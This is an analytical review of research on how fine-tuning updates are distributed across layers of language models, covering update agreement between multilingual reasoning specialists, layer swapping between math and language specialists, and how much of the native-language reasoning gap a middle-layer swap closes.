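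There is some evidence that an identifiable part of an update can control a reasoning trace. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) splits updates into a part that only strengthens or weakens the directions already present in the base model's matrices, and a part that recombines them or adds new ones. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved the model, removing the first part lowered scores on mathematics tests by at most 4.3 points. In the exception, a small model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 lost 20.3 points. It kept changing its approach without reaching an answer, and its average response contained the word "Wait" 172 times, up from 46. The removed part evidently helped the model finish its reasoning.

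Finally, the agreement might have little to do with the training data. The base model's weights determine which inputs and error signals occur during fine-tuning, and pretraining may have left some directions in which the weights change easily. Any further training would then push the specialists the same way. Only this one of the four explanations predicts similar agreement between, say, a French reasoning specialist and a model trained on English news.

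The explanations can all be partly true. A common component of 0.6 might be half habit and a quarter translated content, for instance.

### Does the base model steer all training the same way?

The best-known evidence for a bias in the base model comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different datasets and algorithms. For pairs of these models, they divided the number of weights in a middle layer that had changed in both by the number that had changed in at least one. This overlap averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the weight matrix. If training had changed the same number of weights in each model at random, the overlap would have been 0.37 to 0.47.

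They then tested whether the pretrained weights cause the overlap. In two layers of another model, they rotated weight matrices or reordered the attention heads in ways that left the model's behaviour unchanged but moved its computations to different weights. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in the other layers. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights determines where reinforcement learning makes visible changes.

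Two updates can change the same weights in different directions. The updates (+1, +1, 0, 0) and (+1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights, so their overlap is 1, but their cosine is 0. If the second update were (−1, −1, 0, 0), the cosine would be −1. The finding of Zhu and colleagues is therefore compatible with any cosine between the updates of their five models.

The finding also doesn't carry over easily to supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of the stored weights unchanged in the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, partly because the 16-bit format rounds away very small changes. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that the six language specialists started from, left only 0.6 percent unchanged. If two runs each change 99.4 percent of the weights, their overlap is about 0.99 by chance alone, so the measure can't distinguish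 real agreement from chance. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a single direction in each matrix's update recovered nearly all the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, but not those from supervised fine-tuning, whose updates were 10 to 100 times larger.

Altaf shows that a measure that ignores sign can miss what a model learned. One experiment used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. As a control, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, leaving no overall preference to learn. The strongest directions in the real update overlapped almost equally with those in the control update (0.27) and those in a second real run (0.28). The cosine, which takes account of sign, was 0.040 with the control and 0.084 with the second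 real run, although that run shared only 16 percent of its training pairs with the first.

Cosines between different kinds of training are the most relevant evidence, and they are tiny. Altaf's instruction, Wikipedia and code updates had cosines of 0.003 to 0.006 with one another. One might object that these were short runs and that noise drowned out a real common direction. The repeated runs make it possible to correct for this. If two runs on the same kind of data have a cosine of c_A, and their random parts are independent, then a fraction c_A of each update's squared length is repeatable. For two kinds of data, the cosine between the repeatable parts alone is

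c_AB / √(c_A × c_B)

For instructions and Wikipedia in Qwen2.5, this gives 0.006 / √(0.189 × 0.080), or about 0.05. The other five comparisons in the two models give values between 0.01 and 0.05. So even without noise, updates from the different kinds of training would have pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

Larger models show the same weak agreement between different kinds of training. In *GRRR*, which covers models of up to 14 billion weights, Qi and colleagues found only weak alignment between supervised and reinforcement learning updates that started independently from the same base. Updates from the four domains in *ACLArena*, which used Qwen3-8B-Base, also had almost nothing in common. A general pull of the base model therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 0.6, though none of these studies used long supervised runs in different languages. The base model may still determine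 which direction improves its reasoning or lengthens its traces, while the training data determines whether the weights move that way.

### How much can identical text explain?

Training on identical text can produce almost identical updates, even when the training objective changes. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had one model write four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these solutions with several losses. One loss trained the model to imitate all the solutions, another trained it to imitate only the correct ones, and a third weighted each solution by whether it was correct. The updates from these three losses had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.967 to 0.977.

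The runs had more in common than their text, so this agreement alone doesn't establish the explanation from content. Nikolich and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on the attention matrices only, with the same seed and therefore the same random starting point. When they changed the seed and kept the loss the same, the cosine was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. As in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, the cause is the random half of each adapter, which here largely fixes the input directions of the update. On the output side, the strongest directions from the two seeds still agreed at 0.99. Blending the two updates also left the loss almost unchanged, so both seeds led to essentially the same solution.

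The six language specialists had no random adapters and trained all their weights, so a figure near 0.97 is not a benchmark for them. Two other results from the study are more relevant to the specialists. In the first, the model learned by reinforcement from solutions that it wrote during training, and the cosine with the imitation update fell to 0.025. Nikolich and colleagues conclude that the agreement between losses is partly due to using the same fixed solutions. But the objective, the learning rate and the number of steps also changed, so the change in solutions may not explain the whole drop.

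The cosines between the three imitation losses also stayed above 0.95 at nearly every layer, with no dip near the input. The gradient argument predicts this for identical text, where the inputs and targets match at every layer. For translated text, which has the same meaning in different words, the cosines peak in the middle layers instead.

The same reasoning limits how much digits, formulas and code can explain. Their share of the corpus is unknown, but the lengths of the examples give some indication. The average example is 10,848 tokens long in English and 16,208 in Swahili. If Swahili prose takes twice as many tokens as the English it translates, about half of the English tokens came through translation unchanged. If it takes three times as many, about three quarters did. A few numbers in the text will differ between the two languages because the translation prompt also asked for units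 to be converted to metric.

Tokens that are identical across languages have the same embeddings and the same targets, so on their own they should produce agreement at the ends of the stack as well as in the middle. The low agreement at the ends suggests that gradients from ordinary words outweigh theirs there. Identical tokens alone could explain the peak only if ordinary words contributed much less to the updates in the middle layers than at the ends. It seems more likely that ordinary words also produce similar gradients across languages in the middle. Many identical tokens, such as a number copied from the previous line, are also easy to predict, and a token that the model predicts with near certainty has an error signal close to zero.

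Altaf's code runs suggest that overlapping content still matters a great deal. Reusing nearly all the files raised the cosine between updates from 0.08 to 0.45 in one model and from 0.34 to 0.68 in the other, although part of the increase comes from the second run being longer. Shared words can produce some agreement without shared meaning. In Qwen2.5, updates from scrambled Wikipedia articles agreed with updates from normal ones nearly as well as updates from two ordinary runs on different articles agreed with each other.

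### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Lasbordes and colleagues did not run any of the controls that would distinguish between these explanations. A second French run with a new seed would provide a baseline for interpreting all the others. The studies with repeated seeds used image models, very small language models or adapters, and their results range from about 0.03 to 0.5, so they are not enough for even a rough guess for Qwen3-8B-Base.

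One could test the effect of content by dividing the problems into two halves and training the French specialist on one and the German specialist on the other. Training two French specialists on different halves would show how much agreement falls when only the problems change. Another control would leave digits, formulas and code in the text but exclude them from the loss, so that only ordinary words contribute to it. The weight given to each token can matter a lot. One loss that Nikolich and colleagues tried multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, and this alone reduced the cosine with ordinary imitation to 0.57.

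Training each language on material without reasoning, such as short direct answers or encyclopedia articles, would test whether the agreement is related to reasoning. If French and German specialists trained on translated articles also agreed at 0.6, the weights would not support the word "reasoning" in "reasoning core". But a fall in agreement would not show that reasoning was responsible, because training without reasoning also removes the long traces. Separating the effect of learning to reason from that of learning to write long traces would require traces that keep the usual length and phrasing, including the pauses to check a result, but whose steps don't follow from one another.

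| Change to the experiment | If the cause is a shared reasoning process | If it is the same content | If it is the habit of writing traces | If it is the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different problems in each language | agreement stays high | falls | stays high | stays high |
| No loss on digits, formulas and code | falls slightly | falls if identical tokens are the cause | stays high | stays high |
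| Translated text without reasoning | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Translated traces with invalid steps | falls | stays high | stays high | stays high |

These controls need not use as much compute as the original experiment. In French, training on about 1 billion tokens brought average accuracy to 63.7 percent, compared with 67.3 percent after 10 billion. Runs a tenth as long should be enough to show large differences in agreement, if one compares them only with runs of the same length.

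The gradient argument can be tested on existing models, without further training. Lasbordes and colleagues also trained five English-pivoted specialists, which read questions and write answers in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili but reason in English. They released all their models, but their paper compares only the updates of the native specialists. The French and German English-pivoted specialists learned from nearly the same English traces, so nearly all of their training text was identical. If the gradient argument is right, their updates should agree strongly near the input and output as well as in the middle. If agreement still peaks in the middle, that would count against the argument, or would mean that the outer layers disagree for reasons unrelated to the language of the trace.

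The same pair would roughly substitute for the missing second seed. The more their middle-layer agreement exceeded 0.6, the more of the native specialists' disagreement in those layers would be due to the language of the trace.

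## Do mathematics training and language training change different layers?

The six language specialists all learned the same skill, and the evidence from them is about the direction of their updates. Layer swapping comes from an earlier experiment, in which Bandarkar and colleagues (2024) trained some copies of a model in mathematics and others in a language, then compared how far the weights had moved in each part of the network. They wanted to improve mathematics in languages with almost no mathematical training data.

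The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers trained the mathematics specialists on English word problems, and the language specialists on mixed tasks in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, such as translation and question answering, but no mathematics. Each run used 30,000 to 40,000 examples, and the researchers kept the three best specialists of each kind. A mathematics specialist and a Swahili specialist therefore differ in both the subject and the language of their data. A specialist trained on Swahili mathematics, or on general tasks in English, would have separated the two effects.

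### Where the weights moved

To map the changes, Bandarkar and colleagues averaged the absolute changes in each row of each weight matrix. A row holds the weights that produce one number of the matrix's output. If a row's four weights changed by +0.00003, −0.00001, 0 and 0, its average change would be 0.00001. The researchers then computed the share of rows in each matrix whose average exceeded a threshold.

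The table gives this share, in percent, for one specialist of each kind. The first number in each cell is for attention's value matrix, which computes the information that attention moves between tokens. The second is for the feed-forward network's last matrix.

| Specialist | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 86 / 37 | 84 / 37 |
| Swahili | 68 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 78 / 5 | 89 / 29 |
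| Japanese | 81 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 94 / 2 | 84 / 27 |
| Telugu | 35 / 3 | 40 / 16 | 86 / 2 | 89 / 36 |
| Bengali | 57 / 3 | 52 / 24 | 91 / 2 | 88 / 32 |

The numbers show where each specialist changed most, but they cannot be used to compare how much the two changed, because the threshold was 0.00001 for the mathematics specialist and 0.000019 for the Japanese one.

Bandarkar and colleagues report that language training mainly changed attention, especially in the first and last few layers, while mathematics training changed little in the first half of the network and changed both attention and the feed-forward networks in the second half. Attention's key matrices, which help determine how relevant tokens are to each other, fit this description well. In the Japanese specialist, 92 percent of their rows passed the threshold in layer 1, 4 percent in layer 24 and 92 percent in layer 31.

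The value matrices fit this pattern less well. They changed heavily throughout the upper part of the network in both the mathematics and language specialists. In layer 11, they also changed in the Telugu and Bengali specialists but hardly at all in the mathematics specialist. The two kinds of training differ most clearly in the attention of the first layer and in the feed-forward networks around layer 24. Elsewhere, the changes overlap a good deal.

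The changes are also small enough for rounding to matter. Near a typical weight of 0.01, neighbouring numbers in the bf16 format are about 0.00006 apart. If the researchers stored the finished specialists in bf16, rounding would have erased many small changes to the larger weights, and the maps would partly show where the base model's weights are small.

Other studies found different patterns of change. *CoCo-CoLa* (2025) used the same measure but taught the same task in several languages, so the subject did not vary. Attention changed substantially in the last six layers. In the Llama 3.2 models, the feed-forward networks in those layers also changed in every language except English, as one would expect if language caused those changes. But in Llama 3.1 8B the English specialist changed about as much as the others, which *CoCo-CoLa* tentatively attributes to learning the task or new knowledge.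 *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports the largest changes in the embedding and unembedding matrices, followed by the feed-forward weights in layers 21 to 23. The effect of language training on the weights evidently depends on the language, the data and the base model.

### Undoing part of the mathematics training

Mapping where the weights changed does not show which changes improved mathematics, so Bandarkar and colleagues restored some of the mathematics specialists' weights to their original values. They first kept only the rows that had changed most. To preserve the full improvement in mathematics, they had to keep the changes to more than 70 to 80 percent of the model's parameters, so many of the smaller changes also mattered, at least collectively.

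They then restored whole layers and found that undoing the changes to the first five and the last two left the improvement intact. This is unsurprising for the first five, which had barely changed. The result for the last two is more informative because they were among the most changed layers in the network. In the specialist shown in the table, more than 80 percent of the value matrix's rows had passed the threshold in each of these two layers.

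These two tests are evidence against judging a change's importance by its size, because large changes in the last layers weren't needed, while many smaller ones elsewhere were. The tests don't show that mathematics occupies a small part of the network. The second test freed seven of the 32 layers and kept the other 78 percent, about the same proportion as the first test required. The practical advantage of the second test was that it freed whole layers at both ends of the stack, where the language specialists had changed a lot.

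### Combining two specialists

Bandarkar and colleagues filled those layers with the language specialist's. Their procedure builds a new model from the two specialists without further training:

- The first 3 to 5 layers and the last 0 to 2 come from the language specialist.
- At each boundary, up to 2 layers can be averages of the two specialists' weights.
- All the layers in between come from the mathematics specialist.
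- The embedding and unembedding matrices are averages of the two.

With five layers swapped at the bottom, two at the top and one averaged at each boundary, for example, layers 0 to 4 and 30 to 31 come from the language specialist, layers 5 and 29 are averages, and layers 6 to 28 come from the mathematics specialist. (The published pseudocode has an "or" where it needs an "and". Read literally, it would never average a boundary layer.)

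The averaged layers were meant to smooth the transition between separately trained layers, but they brought no statistically significant benefit. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their specialists had trained too briefly for the hidden states to drift apart, and that longer training would make transition layers necessary. Scores were similar throughout the ranges above, even when no top layers came from the language specialist, so the results give little support to the idea that the top layers in particular must come from it.

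They tested the combined models on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school mathematics problems in each language. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Three specialists of each kind make nine possible pairs per language. The layer swap used default settings, while the figures for averaging all the weights come from the best settings tried.

| Language | Base model | Language specialists | Mathematics specialists | Averaged weights | Layer swap |
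|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The layer swap scored 2.9 points higher than the mathematics specialists in Swahili and 2.6 higher in Telugu, but 1.2 lower in Bengali and 4.2 lower in Japanese. The abstract describes a 10 percent improvement across the four languages over the individual specialists and other merging methods, but the swap and the mathematics specialists have the same average score, 32.7. Choosing the best swap settings for each language raises the swap's average by one point.

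For the Swahili pairs, a single model trained on the Swahili and mathematics data together scored 32.1 on average, almost the same as the swap. The swap lowered accuracy in English from the mathematics specialists' 66.2 percent to 64.7 percent, so their outer layers were not entirely interchangeable with the Swahili ones.

Bandarkar and colleagues offer two reasons for the failure in Japanese. The Japanese specialists were weak, with little improvement on any test, and English mathematics training alone had already raised Japanese scores by 9 points. These reasons explain why there was little to gain, but not why the swap lost 4 points. If the mathematics specialist doesn't need its own outer layers, replacing them with nearly useless Japanese ones should be harmless. Either the Japanese layers did damage, or the mathematics specialist's outer layers help it in Japanese. Testing the mathematics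 specialist in Japanese with the base model's outer layers would show which. The same test in Swahili would show how much of the gain there came from the Swahili specialist.

The advantage over averaging is also open to more than one explanation. Averaging two specialists' weights gives

base model + ½ × mathematics update + ½ × language update

so each specialist contributes only half of its update everywhere. A layer swap keeps the full mathematics update in the middle and the full language update in the outer layers. It might do better because it puts each update where it is useful, or because it doesn't halve them. Adding both updates at full strength in every layer would be a fairer comparison. The two might not interfere much, since Altaf's updates from different kinds of data were almost perpendicular.

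### Training only the layers that are supposed to matter

If mathematics training works mainly through the middle layers, training those layers alone should be nearly as good as training the whole model, and training only the outer layers should fail. Bandarkar and Peng (2025) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse) and three languages (Swahili, Bengali and Telugu). Each dataset had 80,000 examples, about twice as many as before. The models' earlier instruction training had already included a good deal of mathematics.

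To test mathematics training, the researchers trained the models on English word problems and measured accuracy on the English part of MGSM. In one version, they froze some of the weights so that training could not change them. In the other, they trained all the weights and then restored those same ones to their original values. The base models averaged 78.4 percent.

| Parts that keep the mathematics training | Other parts frozen during training | Other parts undone afterwards |
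|---|---|---|
| Only the first 8 and last 4 layers | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| All but the first 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| All but the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Feed-forward networks only, except in the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Everything | 80.1 | 80.1 |

The results match what the hypothesis predicts. Training only the 12 outer layers brought no improvement, while training only the middle layers achieved most of the gain from full training. But in a 32-layer model, the middle split trains 20 layers and the outer split trains 12, so the two differ in size as well as position. Training only 12 of the middle layers would have made a cleaner comparison.

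A larger problem is that full training improved accuracy by only 1.7 points, or about four questions out of 250 per model. The difference between freezing the outer split and freezing the middle split is also about four questions. Elsewhere in the paper, full mathematics training scores 81.3 on what appears to be the same test, 1.2 points more than in this table, so changes in the training run alone may affect the score nearly as much as the choice of which split to freeze.

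Training on general Swahili, Bengali or Telugu data, with no mathematics, raised English accuracy to 79.9, as much as training the middle layers on mathematics did. Some of these gains may therefore come from answering in the expected format or from another general effect of fine-tuning. If so, the test is weak evidence of where mathematical skill is located. Bandarkar and Peng acknowledge that starting from heavily trained models left room for only small improvements.

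### Why undoing can beat freezing

In three of the four partial splits, training the whole model and then undoing the changes to part of it gave higher accuracy than freezing that part from the start. The differences are only 0.3 to 0.7 points, less than two questions per model. But Bandarkar and Peng saw the same pattern when they combined mathematics and language specialists by layer swapping and tested them in the three target languages. Swaps between fully trained specialists averaged 21.5 percent, and swaps between partly frozen ones averaged 20.4 percent. With low-rank adapters, the figures were 20.8 and 20.0. They report the difference as statistically significant.

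The result is surprising because freezing the outer layers lets the middle layers adapt to the network they will run in. Suppose that solving a task requires the changes in the middle and outer layers to add up to 1. If both groups train, each might change by 0.5, and undoing the outer change leaves only half of what is needed. If the outer layers are frozen, the middle layers can change by the full 1. Freezing should therefore work better than undoing the outer change whenever training both groups splits the required change between them in this way.

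Bandarkar and Peng explain the opposite result by analogy with pruning, the removal of weights from a network. Earlier research found that training a full network and then pruning it gives better results than pruning it before training. The surplus weights apparently make a good solution easier to reach during training, even if the finished model doesn't need them.

To explain why swapping does so little damage, they also point to evidence that the effects of small updates are approximately additive:

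effect of both updates ≈ effect of the middle update + effect of the outer update

This explains why removing the outer layers' update need not harm the middle layers' update, but not why undoing the outer update after training works better than freezing the outer layers during training. If the effects on the loss were exactly additive, the middle layers would get the same gradient whether or not the outer layers changed, so the two methods would produce the same middle layers and the same score. Any real difference must therefore come from some interaction between the layers.

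One possible explanation is that when the outer layers are free to change, they learn superficial features of the training data, such as its phrasing, so the middle layers don't have to. A simpler explanation is that the partly frozen models may not have finished learning. Bandarkar and Peng observed that these models converged somewhat more slowly, and every run made only one pass through the data.

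They also tried to assign the two skills to different layers during a single training run. After each batch of mathematics, training changed only the middle layers, and after each batch of the target language, only the outer ones. This method averaged 21.0 percent in the three languages, half a point below layer swapping, although layers trained together might be expected to fit together better than layers from separate specialists. Training all layers on the mixed data gave 20.4 percent, and the base models scored 19.0, so layer swapping, the best method, gained 2.5 points over the base models. Language training alone gave a higher score (20.3) than mathematics training alone (19.6), so the base models' main weakness was probably their Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

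### Weights that a model uses for mathematics

Fine-tuning is not the only way to look for mathematical weights. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, a paper from the student workshop of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) searched existing models without training them. They ran three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems in English, German, French and Hindi, and scored every weight by

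score of W_ij = |W_ij| × size of input j

where the size of an input is its length as a vector of values over all the tokens in a text. A weight scores highly if it is large and multiplies a large input. In each layer they took a fixed top fraction of the weights for mathematics, then removed those that were also in the top fraction for a non-mathematical test, such as reading comprehension. What remained were the "math-specific" parameters for that language.

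They measured the overlap between two languages with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. When each set held the top 10 percent of weights in Llama 3.1 8B, the index for German and French was 0.32 in the first layer, peaked at 0.53 in layer 13 and fell to 0.13 in the last. For English and German it peaked at 0.29, also in layer 13. An index of 0.53 means that the two sets share about 69 percent of their members, and 0.29 means about 45 percent. Two independent random selections would give 0.05.

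The profile resembles the one for update agreement in the six-language experiment, but the two are less independent than they look. All the languages run through the same weights, so the weight magnitude |W_ij| is identical for each language and only the inputs differ. The overlap peaks in the middle layers largely because the inputs there are more alike across languages, which researchers can observe directly in the hidden states. The shared weights also make the random baseline too low, since large weights are more likely to be selected in every language. Shomali and colleagues took the same top fraction from each layer, so their method cannot show which layers matter most for mathematics.

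English had the largest set of mathematics-specific weights in all three models, and Hindi generally had the smallest. Shomali and colleagues connect this with accuracy, since Llama 3.1 8B solved 77 percent of the English problems and 42 percent of the Hindi ones. They suggest that the model's mechanism for mathematics is more widely distributed and robust in English.

A small Hindi set could also result from the selection rule. The initial selection contains equally many weights in every language, so the more mathematics and ordinary reading rely on the same weights, the fewer remain after the subtraction. If features of Hindi itself dominate the model's processing of both kinds of text, the two selections will overlap heavily and the final set will be small, regardless of how many weights the model uses for Hindi mathematics. Shomali and colleagues point out that the larger size of the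 English set also lowers its Jaccard index with every other language.

Shomali and colleagues tested whether the selected weights matter. With a top fraction of 1 percent, setting the English set to zero in Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy on English mathematics by 98 percent of its original value, but on reading comprehension by only 5 percent. The set contains roughly 14 million weights, less than 0.2 percent of the model. This is much stronger evidence of function than a map of changes. But the mathematics test requires the model to write out a solution, while the reading test is multiple choice, so some of the damage may be to the model's ability to write at length. After the intervention, one German solution repeated its wrong answer five times. Slightly enlarging the selected weights sometimes improved accuracy. In the examples the researchers examined, it mostly corrected arithmetic and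 left the reasoning steps largely unchanged.

### Do the layers that change most matter most?

The last layers changed a lot in every specialist that Bandarkar and colleagues mapped, whatever it was learning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OLMo2-13B, where updates were smallest in the early layers and grew steadily after the midpoint. The paper suggests that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it passes back through the network. Optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel differences in gradient strength, so for this explanation to hold, gradients near the output probably also have to be more consistent from step to step. In either case, a layer may change a lot simply because it is close to the output.

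For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, a much larger study, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models from 12 base models on datasets that included mathematics, code and general instructions. As in the other studies, the updates grew larger towards the upper layers. But the size of a layer's update correlated most strongly with the model's overall gain in accuracy about 60 percent of the way through the network, equivalent to about layer 19 in a 32-layer model.

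This correlation is consistent with the undoing experiment, in which the mathematics specialists kept their gains when the changes to their last two layers were undone. But it doesn't prove that changing the middle layers caused the improvement, because datasets that are useful for other reasons might also change the middle layers more.

The size of a layer's update may still help to choose which of two specialists to take that layer from. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) combined an English specialist trained to refuse harmful requests with specialists in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. For each layer, they divided the size of each specialist's update by the size of the base weights, then calculated the result as a share of that specialist's total change. They took the layer from whichever specialist had the clearly larger share,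 and averaged the two if the shares were close. This gave safer answers than swapping fixed blocks of layers in 14 of 20 comparisons, with one tie. On general tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics, it won 11 of 22 comparisons, lost 10 and tied one, which is no better than chance.

In the six-language experiment, update size was even less useful for choosing which layers to exchange, because it was similar across the layers. Lasbordes and colleagues therefore had to use the direction of the updates.

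## What happens when middle layers are moved between language specialists?

Lasbordes and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose by reasoning in the native language rather than English, which has to be known before asking how much a layer swap can recover. In each of the five non-English languages, they compared the native specialist with its English-pivoted counterpart. The two had trained on the same questions and answers and on about the same number of tokens, and only the language of the reasoning traces differed.

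The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks. MGSM-Rev2 is a corrected version of the multilingual grade-school mathematics test, and AIME 2024 and 2025 together contain 60 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. GPQA-Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, Global-MMLU-Lite covers general knowledge, and HumanEvalPlus consists of programming tasks. Because scores vary from run to run, they averaged 30 runs on AIME and 10 on each of the other benchmarks.

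Averaged over the five benchmarks, the native specialists trailed the pivoted ones by 1.9 points in Spanish, 2.7 in French, 3.1 in German and Chinese, and 3.5 in Swahili. Most of the gap came from competition mathematics, where it was 5 to 7 points in four of the languages and 12 in Swahili. In programming, the two differed by at most 2 points. On grade-school mathematics in Swahili, the native specialist was 3.5 points ahead.

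The language of the trace may not account for the whole gap. The length limit removed more examples with native traces than with English ones, so the French native specialist trained on about 448,000 different examples and the pivoted one on 478,000. In Swahili, the native specialist had 14 percent fewer examples than the pivoted one. But the two Chinese models trained on almost exactly the same number of examples and still differ by 3.1 points.

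Translation errors are another possible cause, because the native specialists learned from machine-translated traces and the pivoted ones did not. Lasbordes and colleagues expect better translations to narrow the gap, so they regard their figures as upper bounds.

### Why earlier studies found larger gaps

*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in the same base model. After fine-tuning on 20,000 English traces, the model solved 45.7 percent of the AIME problems in French when it reasoned in English. A copy fine-tuned on 1,000 French traces solved 29.0 percent when it reasoned in French. The difference of nearly 17 points combines the effect of language with that of a twentyfold difference in data.

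Barua and colleagues also trained a model on 1,000 English traces. It solved 33.0 percent of the English problems, only 4 points more than the French model solved in French, though this comparison changes the language of the questions as well as the traces. Unequal data therefore probably explains most of the French gap. It explains less of the gap in other languages, because the models trained on 1,000 translated traces averaged only about 21 percent over nine languages, which included Telugu, Marathi and Swahili.

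The length of the reasoning also matters. When Barua and colleagues tested a model with 32 billion weights on general knowledge, its reasoning traces were a quarter to a half as long as on AIME, and it did better when it reasoned in French or Chinese than in English. On AIME, reasoning in the language of the question lowered its score by an average of 28.8 points. If reasoning in that language slightly raises the chance of an error at each step, the loss will be largest on problems that need many steps. This would explain why competition mathematics also accounts for most of the gap that Lasbordes and colleagues measured.

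Very small training sets can change the language of the traces without restoring accuracy. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 traces in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Nearly all its Thai and Telugu traces were then in the right language, but its accuracy fell, and training on 250 traces recovered little of the loss.

Scores can also fall substantially after fine-tuning on a large training set. Gurgurov and colleagues used about 2.5 million translated examples per language, and supervised fine-tuning lowered scores in mathematics and science by 4 to 11 points in SmolLM3-3B and by 25 to 34 points in OpenThinker3-7B. But they compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, which had already been trained extensively to reason in English, so the drop could come from the change of language or from disturbing a carefully trained model. Reinforcement learning afterwards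 brought the overall scores in German and Italian back to at least their original level.

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent support for a small gap. The study used reinforcement learning on nine models in eleven languages, rewarding correct answers and adding a bonus for writing the trace either in English or in the language of the problem. In the languages used for training, the English bonus gave an average advantage of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in languages such as French and German. These averages leave out combinations of model and language in which the bonus failed to control the language of the trace, and those may well be the hardest cases.

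### Replacing ten of the 36 layers

Lasbordes and colleagues replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French native specialist with the same layers from the English specialist. They kept the French specialist's other 26 layers and its embedding and unembedding matrices, and did not train the hybrid further. The hybrid is publicly available as LightOn's *Qwen3 8B FR Swap*. The French and English specialists had learned the same skills, unlike the mathematics and language specialists of the 2024 method.

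The researchers chose these layers after comparing seven hybrids, each with a different window of ten consecutive layers from the English specialist. For each hybrid, they measured average accuracy on the French benchmarks and language fidelity, the fraction of its traces that an automatic language identifier classified as French.

Replacing only early layers had little effect on accuracy, which rose clearly only when the replaced layers included the middle ones. Fidelity to French stayed near 100 percent when the last replaced layer was layer 22 or earlier, and it collapsed when the replacement extended further. Replacing layers 13 to 22 improved accuracy and kept the traces in French.

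Measuring accuracy alone would have been misleading. A hybrid that has switched to writing its reasoning traces in English may score well just because English reasoning is more accurate, and its user would be no better off than with a pivoted model.

The best window covers the same layers in which update agreement was highest. This is some evidence that update agreement can help predict which layers are exchangeable, but the search was coarse because it used seven wide windows. The useful part of the English specialist could be four layers within the ten-layer window, or extend slightly beyond it. Lasbordes and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a better window.

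The French improvement could be partly luck, because the window of layers was chosen using the same French benchmarks that measured the improvement. But the German, Spanish and Swahili swaps used the same window without a new search, and they gained 2.6, 2.4 and 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 in French. Luck in choosing the window therefore can't explain much of the French gain.

In Chinese, the same window made about 60 percent of the traces switch to English partway through. Lasbordes and colleagues repeated the sweep for the Chinese specialist and chose layers 13 to 20, which kept the traces in Chinese.

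### How much of the gap closes

In French, the native specialist averages 72.36 percent, the swapped model 74.74 and the pivoted model 75.04. The swap therefore closes 2.38 points, or 89 percent, of the 2.68-point gap between the native specialist and the pivoted model. The last column of the table repeats the calculation without grade-school mathematics, for reasons explained below with the French results.

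| Language | Native | Swapped | English-pivoted | Gap closed | Gap closed without grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.36 | 74.74 | 75.04 | 89% | 62% |
| German | 72.59 | 75.15 | 75.67 | 83% | 61% |
| Spanish | 72.41 | 74.80 | 74.32 | all | all |
| Swahili | 66.98 | 69.09 | 70.52 | 60% | 36% |
| Chinese | 70.80 | 71.62 | 73.89 | 27% | 50% |

(These scores are 4.5 to 6.5 points higher than the ones from the series of runs with increasing amounts of data, although the largest training budget and the benchmarks are nominally the same. It is safest to compare scores only within one set.)

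The percentages are less precise than they look because the gaps are small. Based on the reported spread between runs, the standard error is about 0.3 points for each five-benchmark average and about 0.4 for the difference between two averages. The French gain of 2.4 points is six times the latter, so it is not due to sampling noise. The remaining difference of 0.3 points between the swapped and pivoted models could easily be noise. The true share of the French gap that the swap closes might be anywhere from about 60 to 120 percent.

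The Spanish model's 0.5-point lead over the pivoted model is also within the noise, and the 0.8-point Chinese gain is only about twice its standard error. These comparisons don't account for variation from the choice of questions or from chance in training. On AIME, one problem is worth 1.7 points, and a second French specialist trained with a different seed might score somewhat differently.

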